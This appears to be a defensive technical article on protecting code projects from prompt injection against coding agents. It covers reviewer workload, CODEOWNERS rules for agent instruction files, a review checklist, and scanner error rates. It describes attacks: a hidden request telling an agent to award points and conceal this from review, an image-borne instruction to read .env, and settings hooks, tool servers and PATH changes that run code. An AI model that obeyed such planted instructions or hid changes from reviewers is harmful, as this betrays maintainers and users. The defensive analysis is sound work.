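Reviewers now have less time for each change. He et al. studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests eventually rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

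The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests also grew, to 310 for every 100 at the start, so the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

By the same calculation, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the median reviewer still commented in only about three reviews a month, while giving roughly twice as many silent approvals. Maintainers have no way to tell whether a silent approval followed a careful reading.

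He and colleagues found that less careful review of AI-written code did not explain the decline. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. Volume is probably the bigger problem at this company. *On Autopilot?* found less feedback on AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects. The two studies cover different populations, and only the first is known to have compared each author with themselves.

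Other projects may not get more reviewers either. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes research in which more agent activity didn't necessarily mean that more people shared the reviewing.

The company's revert rate stayed flat, and its developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging AI-written code than to open a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss defects and incidents. The measures are even weaker evidence about security, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting the code. If one in every thousand merged pull requests contained an instruction that worked without anyone noticing, the revert rate wouldn't change.

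Human reviewers can catch less as their coverage falls. If hostile pull requests at this company were as likely as others to get a human review, reviewers could catch at most 68% of them, even if they never made a mistake. A project can raise that limit to 100% for the few files that agents load as guidance by requiring human review of every change to them.

### Asking why the project needs it

Unlike a scanner, a reviewer who looks at the change can ask why a small Python library needs a build value from a picture, and reject the change if nobody has a good answer. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the contribution is malicious or work out what the payload does.

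*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* required thousands of these judgements. After template text was removed, 1,019 of the remaining items carried an AI classifier's label of "attack". Manual review confirmed only 32 of those and found 11 other attacks that the classifier had put in a milder category. The reviewers could read the visible text, the repository and, where necessary, its code, while the classifier was given little more than a title, the hidden text and the repository's name. The reviewers were also looking specifically for attacks, which a busy maintainer usually isn't.

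One attack targeted a small game bot whose owner has a coding agent build features that players request. A request for a new command contained hidden instructions telling the agent to give the requester a million points and keep this secret during review. Code that adds points is normal in a game, so a vulnerability scanner would be unlikely to flag it. A person reading the agent's pull request could ask why the command rewards one particular player.

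Only people who know the project can ask such questions, so the required reviewers for instruction files should include someone who knows how the project is built, even if that person isn't a security specialist.

### Required owners

GitHub's CODEOWNERS file can assign such people. For a project that uses several agents, it might contain these lines:

```
AGENTS.md                   @example/agent-owners
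CLAUDE.md                   @example/agent-owners
GEMINI.md                   @example/agent-owners
REVIEW.md                   @example/agent-owners
.claude/                    @example/agent-owners
.cursor/                    @example/agent-owners
.mcp.json                   @example/agent-owners
.gitattributes              @example/agent-owners
/.github/                   @example/agent-owners
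/docs/agents/               @example/agent-owners
```

A name without a leading slash matches files in every folder, including subfolders, where agents also load instruction files. If several patterns match a file, GitHub uses the last one, so these lines belong at the end of CODEOWNERS. The `/.github/` line covers workflows, Copilot's instructions and CODEOWNERS itself, if the project keeps it there.

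By itself, a CODEOWNERS file only requests a review. To make that review mandatory, the project must require approval from code owners and limit who can bypass the rule. If a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

CODEOWNERS doesn't follow references from one file to another, so someone could change a page that an instruction file links to without involving the owners. A project can prevent this by keeping everything its instruction files refer to in one folder, such as `/docs/agents/` in the example, and rejecting references to files elsewhere.

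The extra work should be manageable. If 2% of 10,000 pull requests touch these files and each takes 15 minutes to review, the owners spend 50 hours on them. According to *On Autopilot?*, 86.9% of the projects it studied had no guidelines for using AI agents. Many projects will therefore first have to choose owners.

### A short review procedure

The checklist result in *Less is More* is a warning against long procedures. This one has five steps:

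1. Remember that the file gives instructions to a program that may be able to run commands. Read all of it as source, at the exact commit under review.
2. Open every file it refers to, including images and anything the page has collapsed.
3. For each new instruction, write down what an agent would do if it followed it during an unrelated task.
4. Ask why the project needs the instruction, and confirm the answer with someone or something outside the pull request.
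5. Approve that commit only. If the contributor pushes again, start over.

GitHub can enforce part of the last step by cancelling approvals when new commits arrive. The owner can record the answers from the third and fourth steps in the approval comment. A comment such as "Agents will now run the formatter before each commit, which we agreed in March" takes a few seconds to write and shows that the owner thought about what the instruction does. An owner who can't write such a sentence shouldn't approve the change.

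In Ghostcommit, the second step would have revealed the instruction to read the .env file. Even an owner who skipped the image would have had to explain in the fourth step why new code needed a build value from it. The fake incident report offered an explanation, but the project had no record of the incident.

A project can measure how often its owners question pointless instructions in a diff. With their agreement, a maintainer occasionally submits a harmless one, such as a rule to name every temporary file after a planet, records whether anyone questions it, and removes it if it gets through. If the owners question 15 out of 20, their detection rate for this kind of instruction is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51 to 91%. An attacker would presumably choose something less conspicuous, so the detection rate for real attacks could be lower.

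## Scanners built for agent files, and their error rates

A code owner who reads AGENTS.md carefully can still miss a settings file beside it that starts a program before the agent reads anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes tests of such settings in Codex and Claude Code. These files are a good first target for scanners because their fixed grammar lets a program read them exactly as the harness does.

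### Settings that run code after the trust prompt

Coding agents display a notice telling developers to open only projects they trust. Datadog Security Labs looked at what a repository can run between the developer accepting that notice and typing their first request.

The best-known route is a hook, a command that the harness runs at a set point in a session, such as the start. Three malicious npm packages installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time a developer reopened the affected project. Codex now makes users approve each hook separately and stores a hash of its definition, so changing the definition requires a new approval, but the hash doesn't cover the contents of a script the hook runs.

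The researchers found two routes that don't need a hook. In Codex, a project's settings can define a local tool server, a program that offers the model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Codex started the server as soon as the project opened, without a second approval. In Claude Code, a project's settings can change PATH, the list of folders where the computer looks for programs. Claude Code automatically runs Git at startup, and with the changed list it ran a program from the repository instead of Git.

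Neither route involved the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Skills can have the same problem, because a skill can contain commands that run before the model sees its text, as an earlier post from the same lab showed.

Checking pull requests protects people who use the merged version, but not a maintainer who opens the contributor's branch in an agent to see what it does, because the branch's settings take effect before any merge. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Datadog is developing a product that blocks such attacks, but developers can follow this advice without it.

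### Listing what a pull request would run

A scanner for settings needs a list of the files and keys that can start something or grant a permission.

| Setting | Where to look | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | `.claude/`, `.codex/` | Run a command at a set point in the session |
| Local tool server | `.mcp.json`, `.codex/config.toml` | Start a process on the developer's machine |
| Environment value | `.claude/settings.json` | Change which program runs under a familiar name |
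| Permission | `.claude/settings.json` | Let the agent act without asking, or forbid an action |
| Editor task | `.vscode/` | Run a command when the folder opens |
| Development container | `.devcontainer/` | Run setup commands |
| Command inside a skill | SKILL.md | Run before the model sees the text |

The scanner then compares the project before and after the proposed merge:

1. Parse each known file in both versions. If a file doesn't parse, or a key appears twice in the same place, stop and ask for a person, since the harness may read it differently.
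2. Write one record for each command, hook, tool server, environment value and permission, with its file, key and value.
3. If a record names a file in the repository, add that file's hash to the record.
4. Report every record that exists in only one of the two versions.
5. Report any key that isn't on the scanner's list.

Suppose a contributor reformats a settings file and deletes a line that forbids the agent from reading .env. The diff might show 60 changed lines, but the scanner ignores spacing and order, so it reports only the removed permission rule. The third step covers the gap in Codex's hook approval because the record depends on the script's hash, which changes even when only the script is edited.

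Checking for `command` keys is more dependable than judging prose because a `command` key always starts a command, while the effect of a sentence depends on how a model interprets it. The scanner also gives the same result on every run. Its report doesn't show whether a command is harmful, so the owner of the settings has to decide that by reviewing one line and the script it names.

### What a settings parser misses

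The list of settings will never be complete. Datadog Security Labs offers a text search for about two dozen risky keys, but warns that a repository may be unsafe even if the search finds nothing. For instance, the search doesn't look in Cursor's settings folder. Several runtimes load code named in their environment variables, and any program can give a variable its own meaning, so flagging every change to an environment value is safer than keeping a list of dangerous ones. The fifth step above helps with new keys in known files, but it misses a new file in a new folder until someone adds the format.

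Skills are the bigger gap because they consist mostly of prose. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) searched the skills on ClawHub for twelve kinds of privileged capability, such as shell access or reading credentials. ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. Their detector first checked the structured header of each skill file for a declared setting, then searched the text for patterns. Only 450 of its 153,986 matches (about 0.3%) came from declared settings.

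A text match is weak evidence because a web address in a skill counts as a match for network access. The detector found at least one capability in 85.06% of the readable skills, so a rule that flagged any match would flag most of them, and a person or model has to judge what the matched text is for.

### ASSET's review tool

The group behind Ghostcommit built a prototype that attempts this judgement for pull requests. According to Cyber Security News, ASSET's GitHub app combines four checks:

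- a search for invisible characters
- an analysis of the code's shape, presumably to find structures such as Ghostcommit's long list of numbers
- a model pass over the text of project conventions
- a model pass over embedded images

The app uses Gemma 4, a small open model that runs on one graphics card with 4 GB of memory. A project could therefore run the app on its own hardware without paying a fee for each review.

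Each check covers a channel that another leaves open, but the app probably flags a pull request whenever any check does, so their false positives would add up. Four independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless pull requests would together flag almost 4%. In BewAIre's two stages, the false positive rates multiply instead.

ASSET first tested the app on fifteen classes of attack, and it caught every malicious pull request with no false alarms. The group then tested it on 80 pull requests it had not seen before. The app caught 49 of the 50 attacks, including every variant that used an image, and flagged none of the 30 harmless pull requests.

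### What 80 pull requests can establish

The observed rates are 98% and 0%, but a different sample of the same size could easily have given others. The usual "plus or minus" formula fails here, because with no false positives it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. If *x* is the observed share, *n* the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

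(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 49 detections in 50 attacks, this gives a detection rate between about 90% and 99.6%. When *x* is 0, the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 0 false positives in 30 harmless pull requests, that is 3.84/33.84, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 11%. Showing that it's below 1% would take 381 harmless pull requests with none flagged.

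The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, and attacks in a test set rarely are. If the 50 attacks were variations on 15 ideas and the app caught all 15, the lower limit for its detection rate would be about 80%. *SkillAudit* (2026) tested its own static scanner against 186 planted problems, but these were all in 29 skills, so they may not be independent either.

ASSET built the app and apparently wrote the attacks as well. The group chose the four checks with particular tricks in mind, so the app may do worse against attacks written by others. Formulas for sampling error don't account for this. In a better trial, one team would write the attacks and another would run the app, with neither seeing the other's work beforehand.

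The 30 harmless submissions in ASSET's trial matter as much as the attacks. Joshua Waldrep of PipeLab argues that a false-positive rate means nothing if the harmless cases never look like attacks, according to a summary in the newsletter tl;dr sec. Coverage of the trial doesn't describe the harmless submissions. Thirty ordinary bug fixes would be an easy test for this app, while a fair test would include new build rules in AGENTS.md, emoji, long tables of small integers, and screenshots full of text.

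### Ten attacks in 10,000 pull requests

If 10 of a project's 10,000 pull requests are harmful, a tool with a 98% detection rate catches 9.8 of them on average. Its false alarms come from the 9,990 harmless ones.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 3 | 77% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 11% | 1,100 | Under 1% |

The first row uses the rate that Datadog reports for BewAIre, and the last uses the upper limit from ASSET's trial. A tool that flagged none of 30 harmless submissions could have the false-positive rate in either of the two lower rows, so a maintainer can't plan around that result. Precision can also be this low on real repositories. In the study of hidden text on GitHub, about 3% of the items that the classifier labelled as attacks were actually attacks.

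At a 1% false positive rate, a project that automatically rejected every flagged pull request would turn away 100 honest contributors for every 10 attackers. Having a person review the flagged pull requests instead would do much less harm. At 15 minutes each, the roughly 110 reviews would take about 27 hours. At an 11% false positive rate, reviewing would take about 277 hours, which few projects can spare.

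Human reviewers also miss some of the attacks that a scanner flags. If they recognise only three quarters of them, the combined detection rate is 0.98 × 0.75, or about 74%. Reviewers who have just dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well do worse.

The right response depends on the type of check. A program that finds a tag character in an English build guide can block the merge, because the contributor can see exactly what it found and delete it. If a hook or tool server has changed, the project can hold the merge until the owner approves. If a model flags a paragraph as possibly manipulative, that is a reason to ask a person to review it. If the model flags nothing, the pull request should still get any review the project would otherwise require.

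Narrowing the tool's scope can help more than improving the model. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 pull requests touch files that agents load as guidance, and all 10 attacks are among them. If the tool runs only on those 200, a 1% false-positive rate gives about 2 false alarms and a precision of 84%. Even an 11% rate gives only about 21 false alarms and a precision of 32%. But a tool limited to these files misses attacks elsewhere. The false-positive rate may be higher within this group, because legitimate changes to AGENTS.md also contain instructions to an agent.

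Another approach is to search only for patterns that are rare in legitimate code. Help Net Security's *PRevent* describes a free pull-request scanner from the security company Apiiro that works this way. Apiiro left out rules for running commands because legitimate programs do so often. However, the scanner's rules are designed for code with the comments removed, so they can't find instructions to an agent in a comment.

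### How skill scanners did in tests by others

Several research groups tested scanners for agent skills in 2026. The scanners' error rates may differ on pull requests, because a skill in a registry is a complete package, while a pull request changes a project with a known history. But in both cases the scanner has to decide whether prose addressed to an agent is harmful.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) ran existing scanners on a shared benchmark without retraining or adjusting them. On the benchmark's random test split, a local version of Cisco's scanner almost never raised false alarms but missed most attacks. Another scanner, SkillFortify, found just over half of the attacks and flagged 42% of the harmless skills.

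| Scanner and test set | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 10 in 10,000 are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, random | 6.5% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Cisco, separate sources | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| SkillFortify, random | 55.3% | 42.1% | 0.1% |
| SkillFortify, balanced by source | 56.9% | 49.0% | 0.1% |

Dividing a scanner's detection rate by its false-positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of harm. On the random set, that factor is about 16 for Cisco's scanner and only 1.3 for SkillFortify. A SkillFortify flag is therefore close to worthless as a warning, even though SkillFortify catches more than eight times as many attacks as Cisco's scanner. For both approaches, changing the alert threshold only exchanged missed attacks for false alarms.

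*MaliciousSkillBench* also shows why one test set isn't enough. The second row uses skills from sources kept out of the benchmark's training material. Cisco's scanner wasn't trained on any of the benchmark's material, yet its detection rate fell by more than half, so the difference must come from which skills were in the test.

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's three scanners with human judgement. One uses a language model, one uses static analysis, and the third is VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus engines. Two people with five and seven years of experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, settled their disagreements by discussion, and decided that 69 deserved a flag. The scanners' detection rates against those labels, weighted to reflect the pool the sample came from, ranged from 21.67% to 61.06%.

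A flag in this study meant a definite concern that a person should look at. This covers more than malware, so VirusTotal may have missed cases it wasn't designed to find. But maintainers make a similar judgment when deciding which pull requests to send to an owner.

The results don't describe the whole registry, because Xiong and Zhang used only skills whose exact files they could reproduce, and just 276 of 61,990 qualified. Those skills had not changed since March, while the registry had nearly doubled in size. With 69 flagged skills, sampling error alone is around ten percentage points either way. Even so, the best of the three scanners misses about four in ten concerning skills, so it can't replace review by a person.

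### Adding a language model

A language model should help detect payloads written as ordinary sentences. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested this with Cisco's Skill Scanner, which has an optional model-based analyser. For the scanners that don't use a model, the researchers chose alert thresholds on one set of skills and fixed them before testing on another, so they couldn't tune the thresholds to the test data.

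The threshold for Cisco's ordinary scanner was a single alert. Harmless skills received 1.83 alerts on average, so many must have reached it. Switching on the analyser with Qwen3:8B, a small open model, didn't solve the problem, though a larger model might have done better. ASSET's app also relies on a small model, and its 30 harmless submissions are far too few to show that it avoids the same problem.

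Results for Cisco's scanner vary widely between studies. It flagged 0.4% of harmless skills in one benchmark and produced too many false alarms in the other. In *Context Matters* (2026), which examined skills in two public marketplaces, it failed 16.74% of the skills it scanned, considerably fewer than some other scanners did. The results probably differ because the researchers used different settings, skills and definitions of a positive result. A vendor's false-positive rate is of little use to a maintainer who doesn't know all three.

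The 16.74% figure also limits the scanner's precision in a marketplace. If 1% of the skills were malicious and the scanner caught every one, only about 6% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

### Why the scanners disagree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that of 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of ClawHub's three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by exactly one and only 468 by all three. Xiong and Zhang found that the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills (38%), and *Context Matters* found low agreement among five scanners on 27,111 skills from a different marketplace.

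Simple agreement can mislead, because two scanners that each flag a random 10% of files will still agree 82% of the time, mostly on files that neither flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For ClawHub's scanners, kappa was between 0.045 and 0.082.

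Low agreement doesn't prove that the scanners are bad, because an antivirus engine and a model that looks for excessive permissions could both be right about different skills. In that case, a registry should use both. But blocking every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would have stopped just over half of the skills in *ClawHub Security Signals*, while blocking only those flagged by all three would have stopped 0.7%. Xiong and Zhang conclude that neither a single scanner's verdict nor a majority vote can be treated as the correct answer.

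A maintainer can get a more relevant false-positive rate by running the scanner, with the settings the project intends to use, on the project's last 400 merged pull requests that changed agent files and having someone check whatever it flags. Nearly all 400 are presumably harmless. If 4 of them are false alarms, the false-positive rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.5%. Measuring detection requires a separate set of attacks that the scanner's developers didn't write.

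### Harmless instructions planted on purpose

Some harmless cases are designed to look exactly like attacks. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, plants harmless injections to find submissions that nobody reviewed. If an agent follows such an instruction and the result turns up in a pull request, the submitter evidently didn't read their own changes.

A scanner that flags the planted line has correctly recognised the technique, but the flag is still a false positive under the definition used here because the contribution is harmless. Security projects get similar false positives on documentation that quotes injections and on test files for their own scanners. These cases belong in any test set of harmless contributions, preferably with their own error rate, since a scanner might handle ordinary changes well but flag all of these cases.

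A scanner that reads the whole instruction file, as a reviewer should, will flag a planted line again whenever anyone edits that file. If 200 of 10,000 pull requests edit it, the scanner flags all 200. Even if those include all 10 attacks in the set, its precision is 5%.

The project can remove repeated findings by comparing those for the pull request with those for the target branch, as it would for old findings in code. It can also keep a list of approved exceptions on the target branch, each with the hash of the exact text, its file, and the approver's name. Changing one word then brings the alert back. Exempting anything labelled "test" or "canary" would be much less safe, because an attacker could add the same label.

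The planted instruction also lets the project use a very simple program to search each pull request for the result the instruction asks for. The program needs no model and should almost never flag a submission that somebody has read carefully. It can miss an agent's submission, though, because the agent may ignore the instruction.
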